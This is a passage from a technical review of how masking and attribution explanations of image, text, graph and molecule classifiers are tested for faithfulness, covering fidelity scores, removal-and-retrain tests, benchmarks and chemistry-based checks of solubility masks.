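Connected passages should lower comprehensiveness, because some of the words they select are filler. If the test removes six words, a scattered explanation can select six words of praise, while two phrases of three words each may include only two. The ablation, which leaves out one term at a time, is consistent with this. Without the width term, comprehensiveness rises from 0.518 to 0.535 and span overlap falls from 0.163 to 0.091. The rise is only 8% of the gap to Shapley sampling, so readability seems to lower MaRC's comprehensiveness only slightly. But this ablation removes the reward for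 large widths and keeps the spreading formula, so a version with an independent weight for every word would better test how much connectedness lowers comprehensiveness.

The term for hidden words matters much more. Without it, comprehensiveness drops to 0.304, as one would expect if the masks then miss repeated evidence.

For photographs, they tested 500 ImageNet images.

| Method | ResNet-101: sufficiency | ResNet-101: comprehensiveness | ViT-B/16: sufficiency | ViT-B/16: comprehensiveness |
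|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's method | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.641 | 0.261 | 0.641 |
| Transition attention maps | – | – | 0.146 | 0.658 |

MaRC has the best sufficiency scores for both networks, though its lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet-101 is negligible. Integrated gradients does better than MaRC on comprehensiveness but much worse on sufficiency. It often marks single pixels all over the image. Removing those pixels quickly disrupts a classifier, but keeping only them leaves it little to recognise. Transition attention maps, which trace information through a vision transformer, do nearly as well as MaRC on sufficiency and better on comprehensiveness, so a method can do well on both.

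Connectedness may matter less for text than for images. Shapley sampling scores words individually, yet it has the best results on both measures for text. This may be because a word like "awful" means much the same without its neighbours, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. Brinner and Zarrieß did not test Shapley sampling on images, so this remains a guess.

Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that their explanations will be incomprehensible if the network's reasoning doesn't resemble a person's. Carter and colleagues' work on overinterpretation raises the opposite worry. If a classifier really relies on scattered pixels, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible regions could convince people that the classifier works as intended. A good test would be to use the handwritten digits from Carter and colleagues' earlier study and optimise masks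 for both of its networks, with and without a smoothness term. If smoothing made the two networks' masks look alike, it would have hidden a real difference between the networks.

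## Testing faithfulness by removal

The fifth premise behind a masking explanation is that someone can check the result. The usual check removes units again, starting with those the explanation ranks highest or lowest, and measures how much the prediction changes. It needs no human judgement, and the arithmetic is the same for a photograph, a review and a molecule. But removing units in the test can cause the same problems as masking them to produce the explanation.

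### One test with three names

Researchers who study graph networks call the scores Fid+ and Fid−, short for fidelity. With r for the explanation,

Fid+ = average of [ f(x) − f(x without r) ]

Fid− = average of [ f(x) − f(r) ]

where f is the probability of one class and the average covers all test inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats a high Fid+ as a sign that the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid− as a sign that it is sufficient. Another version counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so it measures lost accuracy.

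Suppose a model classifies molecules as mutagenic or harmless, and gives the correct class these probabilities:

| Molecule | Complete | Explanation removed | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Fid+ is 0.325 and Fid− is 0.075 when measured in probabilities. When measured in accuracy, Fid+ is 0.50, because the model gets three complete molecules right and only one after the removal. The explanation alone changes two of the four predictions, C from right to wrong and D from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in the accuracy, so Fid− is 0, which looks perfect. The 2.9-point fall in accuracy for the film-review masks could hide the same kind of cancellation. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists two measures that avoid it: the share of graphs for which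 the explanation alone gives the original prediction, and the share for which removing the explanation changes the prediction. Both are 50% here.

Tests on images usually remove pixels step by step. MoRF (most relevant first) starts with the highest-ranked pixels, and LeRF (least relevant first) starts with the lowest-ranked. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for images and text, averages the fall in the prediction over all steps. For example, a model might output 0.2 for an empty input and have four input units that add 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

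| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Least relevant first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.22 |

After two steps, the first row gives the comprehensiveness score of a two-unit explanation, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The second row gives its sufficiency score, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The three fields therefore use nearly the same pair of tests:

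| | Images | Text | Graphs | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | MoRF | Comprehensiveness | Fid+ | High |
| Keep only the explanation | LeRF | Sufficiency | Fid− | Low |

DeYoung and colleagues use the class that the model predicted, whereas the accuracy version of Fid uses the correct class. The model misclassifies molecule D, so an explanation that leads it to the correct class improves Fid−, even though the explanation doesn't preserve the model's original prediction.

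None of these scores accounts for the size of the explanation. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explanation consisting of the whole input gets the best possible score. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of equal size.

### When no class can flip

A solubility model outputs a number rather than a class, so Fid+ can't be measured as a drop in accuracy. The obvious substitute is the size of the change in the prediction, |f(x) − f(x without r)|, but this can miss units that matter when their effects cancel. Suppose a model predicts −2.0 for a molecule with an OH group and a carbon chain. If removing the OH group lowers the prediction and removing the chain raises it by the same amount, removing both may leave it at −2.0, giving a measured change of zero.

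| Removed | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OH group | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Carbon chain | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Both | −2.0 | 0 |

An explanation that contains both parts is right, yet its Fid+ is 0. Testing the units that raise the prediction separately from those that lower it avoids this problem. Janisiów and colleagues did this when they hid the atoms with the strongest effect in one direction.

Removal also makes a molecule smaller, and smaller molecules tend to dissolve better, so removing almost any group of carbon atoms may raise the predicted solubility. Removing random fragments of the same size and subtracting their average effect would help control for this. A change of 0.5 in log solubility also has no fixed relation to a change of 0.5 in a probability. Dividing each change by the spread of the model's predictions across the dataset would make the scores easier to compare.

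The comparison should also use the model's own prediction, not the measured solubility. If Fid− measured the increase in error, the masks of Phillips and colleagues would score 0.831 − 0.846 = −0.015, which is better than the complete molecule's score of 0.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, apply a removal test to a different continuous output, a model's uncertainty, measured as the variance among its repeated predictions. They replace the features that score highest in explaining the uncertainty, one after another, and record how the variance changes. Removing the features responsible for the uncertainty should lower the variance, which cannot fall below zero, so the test has a clear direction. Solubility has no such lower limit, and removing an important group can raise or lower it.

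### Training on the test

A mask maker learns by hiding units and measuring how the prediction changes, and Fid− scores the mask in the same way. Apart from the penalty and any rounding of the mask, the score is the same as the training loss. MaRC's loss even includes terms for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A good score shows that training worked, but this overlap gives mask makers an advantage over methods like integrated gradients, which never optimise the score.

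If the base model is frozen and the inputs are new, a low Fid− still shows that the visible units are enough for the prediction when the hidden ones are filled with this replacement value, but not that the model relied on them in the complete input. For example, a black mask may create false edges that happen to support the right class. A test with black patches recreates those edges and gives the mask a good score, while a test with blur would probably expose the problem. Training with one replacement and scoring with another is therefore an easy safeguard. In one consistency test on molecules, changing the replacement was enough to reverse the order of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

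*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in using the test for training. The researchers collect explanations from up to 14 existing methods, score each with ten removal-based measures and discard those that do poorly on any of them. A network learns to imitate the rest. A second loss trains it to make the summed scores of random sets of units correlate with the change in the prediction when those units are removed. Four of the ten measures test this same correlation. The final comparison also uses the ten measures, and DeepFaith ranks first or ties for first in all 12 tasks.

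Training on the measure did not guarantee a good score. On film reviews, the network's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.708 with only the correlation loss and 0.189 with both losses. Even so, the ranking mainly shows that a network can learn to do well on these measures.

Guo and colleagues argue that a mapping optimal on all ten measures could stand in for the missing correct explanation. In their proof, they assume that one list of scores gives the best possible correlation for every choice of removed units. Such a list may not exist when units interact. For example, a model might use unit A when a third unit, the switch, is visible and unit B when the switch is hidden.

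| Removed | Fall in the prediction |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0 |
| A and the switch | 0 |
| B and the switch | 1 |

The first two rows require A to score higher than B, and the last two require the opposite, since the switch adds the same amount to both sums. No list of scores satisfies all four rows, although the model's behaviour is simple to describe.

### A fall that random pixels can cause

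A prediction may fall because the model has lost evidence, or because the masked input is out of distribution and the model responds erratically. Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, show how large the second effect could be. Their table gives MoRF and the difference between MoRF and LeRF, so LeRF can be calculated.

| Ranking of the pixels | MoRF | LeRF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
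| Random | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.332 | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.332 | 0.377 |

Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order, most relevant first (MoRF), reduces the prediction only slightly more than removing them in random order. Grad-CAM is clearly better than random when scored by the difference between the MoRF curve and the curve for removing the least relevant pixels first, because any confusion that affects both curves equally cancels out. Integrated gradients scores best on MoRF alone, while Grad-CAM scores best on the difference.

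The mismatch can be extreme for molecules. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, researchers usually take the NO₂ group as the correct explanation. Zheng and colleagues note that this group has only two bonds, while the molecules are much larger. Under Fid−, a network trained on whole molecules has to classify this fragment alone.

How sensitive models are to removal varies widely with the kind of data. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set random parts of the input to zero and measured accuracy. The last column shows results for a copy of each model that they trained further on randomly masked inputs.

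| Data | Base model | Complete | 5% hidden | 10% hidden | 10% hidden, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | ResNet | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% | 73.0% |
| | Vision transformer | 50.3% | 46.2% | 39.9% | 47.3% |
| Boiler sensors | LSTM | 80.1% | 67.8% | 61.5% | 73.2% |
| | Convolutional | 82.2% | 68.9% | 57.9% | 63.9% |
| Film-review sentences | LSTM | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
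| | Transformer | 80.9% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 78.9% |

The ResNet loses 31 points when a tenth of the pixels are hidden, but the LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, loses less than three when a tenth of the words are hidden. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text models are robust to removal and that plain fidelity scores are usually good enough for these models. The loss may also be small because most words in a review express no opinion and random removal usually misses the few that do. A fidelity test removes exactly those few words, so it could still leave an odd sentence.

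### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a removal test for images that addresses the problem of masked images being unfamiliar to the original network. It applies the explanation method to every training image, removes the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new network on what is left. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels contained information about the class that the other pixels could not replace. Unfamiliarity can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the new network was trained on masked images.

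However, the outline of the removed region can reveal what was there, as with the mask shaped like sunglasses. If an explanation covers every aeroplane exactly, the new network can learn to recognise the aeroplane-shaped gaps, so its accuracy stays high and the precise explanation looks worthless. Yao Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022.

ROAR also measures the information in the dataset, which may differ from what the base model used. If a review praises its film twice and the base model relies on the first passage, a model retrained without that passage can learn to use the second. Andreas Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text to account for this redundancy. They mask the words ranked as important, retrain, rank the remaining words again with the new model, and repeat. This uncovers the second passage, but the new ranking explains the retrained model rather than the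 base model. In later work, Madsen and colleagues instead trained a language model to cope with masked words from the start, so they could test the same model they were explaining. This only helps people who can still choose how to train the base model.

Retraining also takes time. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of two explanation methods on small photographs, ROAR took 7,378 seconds, of which 5,772 were spent training two networks. For solubility, the size of the dataset would be a bigger problem than time. ESOL is so small that two networks trained on the same data could differ by more than the effect being tested.

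### Removing only some of the bonds

Zheng and colleagues (2023) designed robust fidelity for graphs. It leaves the base model unchanged and removes less of the input than ordinary fidelity does. For Fid+, it removes each bond of the explanation with a small probability. For Fid−, it keeps the whole explanation and randomly removes a few of the other bonds. It repeats the removal and averages the change in the prediction. They used a removal probability of 0.1 and 50 repetitions. At a probability of 1, the method becomes ordinary fidelity. At 0, it removes nothing, so every explanation scores 0.

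One test of the scores used data in which a known pattern, such as the NO₂ group in MUTAG, determines the label. The altered explanations came from removing up to 90% of the pattern's edges at random and adding up to 90% of the edges outside it. A good score should get steadily worse as the explanation moves away from the pattern, so its correlation with that distance should be −1 for Fid+ and +1 for Fid−.

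| | Plain Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Plain Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG, GIN | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid, GCN | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

For the GCN on molecules, plain fidelity is almost useless for ranking the explanations, while robust fidelity ranks them perfectly. In the last row, where the task is to classify nodes in artificial graphs, both versions rank them backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalises poorly on this dataset. If so, the network may not rely on the known pattern, and the reversed ranking could be correct. The test treats the pattern that determines the label as the correct explanation, but a faithful explanation should show what the model uses.

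Gentle removal can miss features that a model depends on, because robust Fid+ measures the effect of slight damage to an explanation, not of removing all of it. For example, a model may need only one of the two bonds in NO₂ to make its prediction. If each bond is removed with a probability of 0.1, both remain in 81% of the draws and both disappear in only 1%. The prediction therefore rarely changes, and robust Fid+ will be close to 0 even though the model depends entirely on the pair.

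### Fine-tuning on random masks

F-Fidelity combines gentle removal with extra training. Zheng and colleagues (2024) proceed as follows, for an input with n units and an explanation that contains the s highest-ranked units:

1. Copy the base model and train the copy further on inputs with a random share of up to β of their units removed. They use β = 0.1.
2. For Fid+, randomly remove half of the explanation's units, but never more than βn units.
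3. For Fid−, randomly remove half of the units outside the explanation, with the same upper limit.
4. Record whether the copy's prediction is correct before and after each removal, and take the difference.
5. Repeat the removal 50 times and average over all draws and inputs.

For an image of 1,024 pixels, the limit is 102. Fid+ therefore removes 50 pixels from a 100-pixel explanation, but only 102 from a 500-pixel one, because half (250) would exceed the limit. The copy's training included damage on this scale. Because the training masks are random, the copy, like Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, cannot learn from them to associate a hole's shape with a class.

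The copy also serves every explanation method, so adding another one takes little extra time. F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds, including 2,925 for training, to run a comparison that took ROAR 7,378 seconds. Each further method would add about 550 seconds with F-Fidelity and roughly 3,700 with ROAR.

To find out which score is most reliable, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they knew. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into an existing explanation, usually 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, so the noisier versions should score worse. They then removed between 5% and 95% of the input, averaged each score over these amounts and correlated the averages with the noise level. For scores of the Fid+ type, −1 is a perfect result and +1 means the order is exactly reversed.

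| Data and base model | Explanation | Plain Fid+ | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Movement sensors, convolutional | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
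| Boiler sensors, LSTM | Integrated gradients | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film-review sentences, LSTM | Integrated gradients | −1.00 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film-review sentences, transformer | Integrated gradients | −0.94 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity has the best or joint best result in every row, but most of its improvement over plain fidelity comes from partial removal. The extra training makes the clearest difference for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, though F-Fidelity still reaches only −0.60 there and −0.26 with LayerCAM, a related method. Text leaves little room for improvement.

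The second row probably results from the shape of the removed region. Grad-CAM highlights compact areas, and noise breaks them up into scattered pixels. Scattered holes confuse a convolutional network more than one large hole does, as Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments with hidden patches suggest, so the noisier explanation gets a higher plain Fid+. ROAR's near-perfect reversal is consistent with the leak through the mask, because a retrained network can recognise the outline of a compact hole but not of scattered ones.

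Fid− seems to avoid the problem, with a correlation of 1.00 for all four scores in each of the three image rows, though scattered holes may contribute to this success too. Noise also scatters the pixels outside the explanation, so removing them confuses the model more and raises Fid−, which happens to be the right direction for a noisier explanation. On the boiler data, where this coincidence doesn't help, the correlations for the LSTM are 0.22 for plain Fid−, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for robust fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

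The noise experiment is a sound minimum test, because a score that ranks noise above a reasonable explanation is not worth using. It doesn't show that a score can distinguish between two good explanations, or that the explanation without noise was faithful.

F-Fidelity's main weakness is that it tests explanations of the base model on a different model. The copy of the ResNet is almost as accurate as the original on complete photographs (73.1% against 73.2%), and Grad-CAM's maps for two such networks look similar. But for the boiler data, the extra training changed the convolutional network's accuracy from 82.2% to 86.4%, so the copy differs considerably from the original. A larger β also made the copy of the ResNet agree less often with the original. The training may remove the fragile dependencies that an explanation ought to reveal. If a classifier recognises pizzas by a few pixels of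 the table and the copy no longer does, F-Fidelity will penalise the explanation that correctly points to the table.

The score can also help choose the size of an explanation. For an idealised model with clear levels of importance and a correct ranking, Zheng and colleagues prove that F-Fidelity's Fid+ rises until the explanation contains all the most important units. It eventually falls as less important ones dilute the explanation. On coloured digits covering 10% to 25% of the image, the curves changed direction at about the right sizes. Real explanations seldom have such clear levels, and their curves bend gradually.

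### Do the rankings carry over?

The explanation method that does best on photographs may not do best on molecules. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest test of whether rankings of methods carry over from one kind of data to another. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness, to photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. The rankings mostly carried over between datasets and network types within one kind of data, but often changed between kinds of data.

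LIME's faithfulness rank varied widely with the kind of data. It had the worst average rank of any method for photographs (14.7 out of 17) and the best for point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Its average rank for scans was 8.8 out of 17. Klein and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to LIME's need for someone to group pixels into regions, because its results depend strongly on the grouping. They recommend expected gradients, which averages slopes over many starting points, as a first choice for all three kinds of data, although its average faithfulness rank for point clouds was only 8.0 out of 14.

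The measures also disagreed with one another. Klein and colleagues tested whether the measures ranked each method more consistently than chance on photographs. For occlusion and three other methods, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases. Anyone who reports a single measure can therefore make a method look good or bad by their choice of measure. Among Li and colleagues' five measures, MoRF had a correlation of only 0.29 with the difference between MoRF and LeRF, even though that difference is calculated from MoRF.

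One of Li and colleagues' other measures compares an explanation with the average explanation for several models. It does not depend on removal, but it is a doubtful test of faithfulness because a model with an unusual flaw should have an unusual explanation, which would score lower on this measure.

LATEC leaves out language because text has its own methods and measures. *DeepFaith* does include it, and six older methods appear in all of its tasks. Averaging their ranks within each kind of data gives:

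| Method | Images (6 tasks) | Text (4 tasks) | Tables of numbers (2 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.3 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Occlusion | 8.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| LIME | 9.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Saliency | 11.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

Only the order within a column is comparable, because the image tasks include more methods. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's effect with a reference input, ranks second for images, last for text and first for tables. Occlusion ranks fourth for images and first for text. The rank correlation between the image and text columns is 0.14. Some of these differences may come from the settings, since Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation, far too few to estimate the effects of many patches or words. The small sample may matter less for a table with few columns.

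Schiller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 for explanations of uncertainty, using handwritten digits and a table of wine measurements. Most of their eight measures ranked the methods consistently from one input to the next, but agreed little with each other. A stable ranking therefore does not prove that a measure captures faithfulness.

### The missing molecules

M4, LATEC and DeepFaith all leave out molecules. Of the studies in the table below, only the one on robust fidelity includes them.

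| Study | Images | Text | Other data | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| LATEC | Yes | No | Scans, point clouds | No |
| DeepFaith | Yes | Yes | Tables | No |
| F-Fidelity | Yes | Yes | Time series | No |
| Schiller and colleagues | Yes | No | Tables | No |
| Robust fidelity | No | No | Artificial graphs | Yes, mutagenicity |

The molecules in that study come from MUTAG, which has only two classes, so the results do not cover solubility. Janisiów and colleagues' consistency test does cover solubility, but only for graph networks. Results on other data give little reason to expect a method that does well on photographs to also do well on SMILES strings. A first step would be to hide 5% and 10% of the characters at random and measure how much SMILES2vec's error rises. If it rose as sharply as the ResNet's did, plain removal scores would be unreliable for SMILES2vec.

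Another way to test explanation methods is to apply them to models whose rules are known. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial datasets with small networks built by hand to follow a simple rule, and also includes trained models for images and text. In one rule, a feature matters when its value is zero, like a patient's heart rate. Replacing this value with zero changes nothing, so a removal test would score the feature as irrelevant, which the known rule shows is wrong.

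XAI-Units doesn't include molecules either, but its approach could work for them. One could build a network that counts oxygen atoms and give it each molecule as a drawing, a string and a graph. The correct explanation would be the same oxygen atoms each time, so any difference between the masks would come from the method or the form of the input. A method could still pass this test and fail on a trained network with a more complicated rule.

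## Checking explanations against people, chemistry and measurement

Removal scores depend only on the base model, so they can't show whether an explanation agrees with anything outside that model. Researchers usually compare explanations of photographs with object outlines, and explanations of text with passages that readers have marked. For molecules, they can use chemical rules about which atoms matter, artificial properties with a known formula, and laboratory measurements.

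### Object outlines

In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies inside the object's outline. A hard mask has no single highest-valued pixel, so *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) makes masks of four sizes for each photograph, adds them up and blurs the sum.

Other scores use the whole mask. Suppose a dog covers 300 pixels and a mask keeps 100, of which 80 lie on the dog. Precision, the share of the mask that lies on the object, is 80/100 = 0.80. Intersection over union, the shared area divided by the area that either one covers, is 80/320 = 0.25. A mask of only the dog's head can therefore have high precision but low intersection over union. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) uses precision and counts a hit when more than half of the mask lies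 on the object, because the pointing game can give zero to a mask that follows the object's border.

All these scores assume that the classifier uses the object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they suggest that the classifier relies on something unexpected, such as the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that an unfaithful explanation can also land on the object. A method that highlights anything conspicuous would often do so, and *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions inserted into medical scans may inflate scores for this reason.

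### Passages that readers marked

ERASER contains seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed intersection over union from image research and applied it to words, with a threshold of 0.5 for a match.

Readers don't fully agree with each other either. On film reviews, agreement between individual readers and the majority was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers also often mark only enough text to justify the label. If a review praises its film twice and the reader marks one passage, an explanation that highlights the other counts as wrong. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people mark *all* the evidence in some reviews.

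*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that, for a set of common-sense questions, people were instructed to highlight the words that justified the correct answer. Their highlights explain why the answer is correct, but a model may have reached the same answer in another way.

Agreement scores also need a chance level, which ERASER provides by ranking the words at random.

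| Ranking of the words | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Common-sense questions: agreement | Common-sense questions: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

LIME's agreement of 0.544 on the common-sense questions is below chance, even though it is higher than attention's 0.417 on film reviews. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that people marked, which is high for short questions. LIME has the best comprehensiveness and the worst agreement of the three methods on both the common-sense questions and the film reviews.

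### A faithful explanation of a bad model

The table below compares two masks for the earlier example of a classifier that recognises pizzas by the tabletop underneath them. One mask is faithful, and the other always marks the main object, whatever the classifier does.

| | Classifier uses the pizza | Classifier uses the table |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful mask | Matches the outline | Misses the outline |
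| Mask that always marks the main object | Matches the outline | Matches the outline |

A faithful explanation of the bad classifier should fail the check, so a method whose explanations always pass can't reveal the classifier's fault.

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues found real cases of this in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). They labelled molecules by 16 artificial rules and trained two graph networks to predict the labels. One rule required an NH₂ group, an oxygen between two carbons, and a ring of six carbons. Both networks predicted its labels on new molecules with an AUC of at least 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers then used integrated gradients to rank the atoms in each molecule. The AUC for ranking atoms in the rule above the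 others was only 0.70 for one network and 0.60 for the other.

Where the explanations scored poorly, either they or the networks could have been wrong. McCloskey and colleagues tested this by changing molecules at the atoms with unexpectedly high scores. In one case, the network's predicted probability fell from 0.97 to 0.20, although the altered molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such failure for every rule with poorly scoring explanations, and concluded that the networks had not learned those rules.

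Another test used a rule that chemists might propose for binding to the protein ADRB2. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain leading to a charged nitrogen. The network's AUC was a perfect 1.0, but the AUC of the explanations was 0.11, far below chance. The explanations consistently highlighted only the nitrogen group. An explanation would score 0.11 (1/9), for example, if it ranked the nitrogen above every atom outside the pattern and the pattern's other eight atoms below them all. The network also gave a probability of 0.995 to a slightly altered molecule that no longer satisfied the rule.

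These failures are good evidence against the networks, but weaker evidence that every highlighted atom mattered. Making changes of the same size at low-scoring atoms would have been a useful control.

### The 88% check for solubility masks

The 88% agreement with textbook chemistry is the only numerical evidence that the solubility masks make chemical sense. Goh and colleagues counted compounds with a log solubility above −1 as soluble and those below −5 as insoluble, and left out those in between. They expected the masks to favour oxygen and nitrogen in soluble compounds, and carbon and the halogens (fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine) in insoluble ones. The 88% is the "top-3 accuracy" they reported after checking the three characters with the highest weights.

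Phillips and colleagues repeat the result but print the cut-offs the wrong way round, with soluble compounds at or below −1 and insoluble ones at or above −5. This is presumably a misprint, since a compound at −3 would be in both groups.

Goh and colleagues list four molecules with their top characters. The last column below gives the probability that three atoms chosen at random would include at least one expected atom.

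| Molecule | Top three | Expected atoms | Correct | Random atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1ccncc1 (soluble) | c, c, n | The nitrogen | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| O=Cc1ccco1 (soluble) | C, c, o | Both oxygens | 1 of 3 | 71% |
| Two rings with two chlorines (insoluble) | c, c, c | Every atom | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Three fused rings, all carbon (insoluble) | c, c, c | Every atom | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Neither study defines top-3 accuracy. If one correct character among the top three is enough, as the name suggests, the masks score 100% on these molecules. If most of the three must be correct, they score 50%. If the score is the share of correct characters, it is 8/12, or 67%. Pyridine can have at most one correct character because it contains only one nitrogen. In the second molecule, the mask identified the oxygen in the ring but missed the other one.

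Neither study reports a chance level. If these four molecules were typical and one correct atom were enough, choosing atoms at random would score 80%, so 88% would be a small improvement. The chance level would be somewhat lower if the random choice could include ring digits and parentheses; for pyridine, it would be 38% (3/8). Four molecules are far too few to estimate the true figure, but anyone with the dataset could calculate it without training a model. Separate results for the two groups would also help, since almost any mask passes on an insoluble compound made of carbon and chlorine.

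The chemical rule is also crude. A high logP means that a compound prefers oil to water. Crippen's method, a standard formula, estimates logP by adding up a value for every atom. It has 28 classes of carbon, and *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators* (2024) gives their values as −0.82 to 0.54, so some carbons lower a molecule's logP. For comparison, a nitrogen in an aromatic ring contributes about −0.32 in an example from *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022).

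Even a result well above chance might be weak evidence about SMILES2vec, because the mask maker learned from measured solubilities and could have learned the rule itself. One could test this by replacing SMILES2vec's weights with random numbers, training a new mask maker and repeating the check. If the agreement stayed near 88%, it would not depend on anything SMILES2vec had learned. *SVD-Fusion CAM* includes a similar control for images, since a method can do well on both object outlines and removal tests while largely ignoring the model.

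*Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) compares explanations with annotations that experts made before the models were built, so the explanations can't have influenced the experts.

### Properties with known contributions

Chemists seldom know how much each atom contributes to a measured property, but they can invent a property for which they do know. For example, if the property is the number of nitrogen atoms minus the number of oxygen atoms, each nitrogen contributes 1, each oxygen −1 and every other atom 0.

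Known atom contributions can be used to check an explanation only if they are contributions to the property the model predicts. An earlier benchmark trained models on measured solubility and used Crippen's atom values for logP as the correct explanation. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) objects that solubility and logP are correlated but not the same, so a good explanation of a solubility model need not match those values. It suggests training a model on Crippen's logP instead.

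Matveieva and Polishchuk (2021), in *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models*, built six such datasets and explained each model by removing one atom at a time. Their scoring is stricter than the 88% check. If a molecule has n atoms that should score high, only the n highest-ranked atoms count. For example, if two atoms are correct and an explanation ranks only one of them in its top two, it gets 1 out of 2.

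| Property | Model | Accuracy (R²) | Correct atoms in the top n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogens | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Nitrogens minus oxygens | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Nitrogens minus oxygens | Linear model using pairs of atoms | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The graph network predicts the difference as well as the linear model, but its explanations are much worse. They often give the largest scores to atoms next to the correct ones. Matveieva and Polishchuk suggest that the removal method may not suit graph networks, or that the network may have learned complicated patterns correlated with the simple rule. In the second case, the explanations could be faithful to the network and still score poorly.

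Two of the other datasets show problems caused by removal and correlation. In one, a molecule is active if it contains at least one amide group, a particular arrangement of nitrogen, carbon and oxygen. For the graph network, the share of correct atoms in the top n was 0.98 for molecules with one amide group, 0.56 with two and 0.44 with three. Removing one of several groups hardly changes the prediction, as with the film review that makes its point twice.

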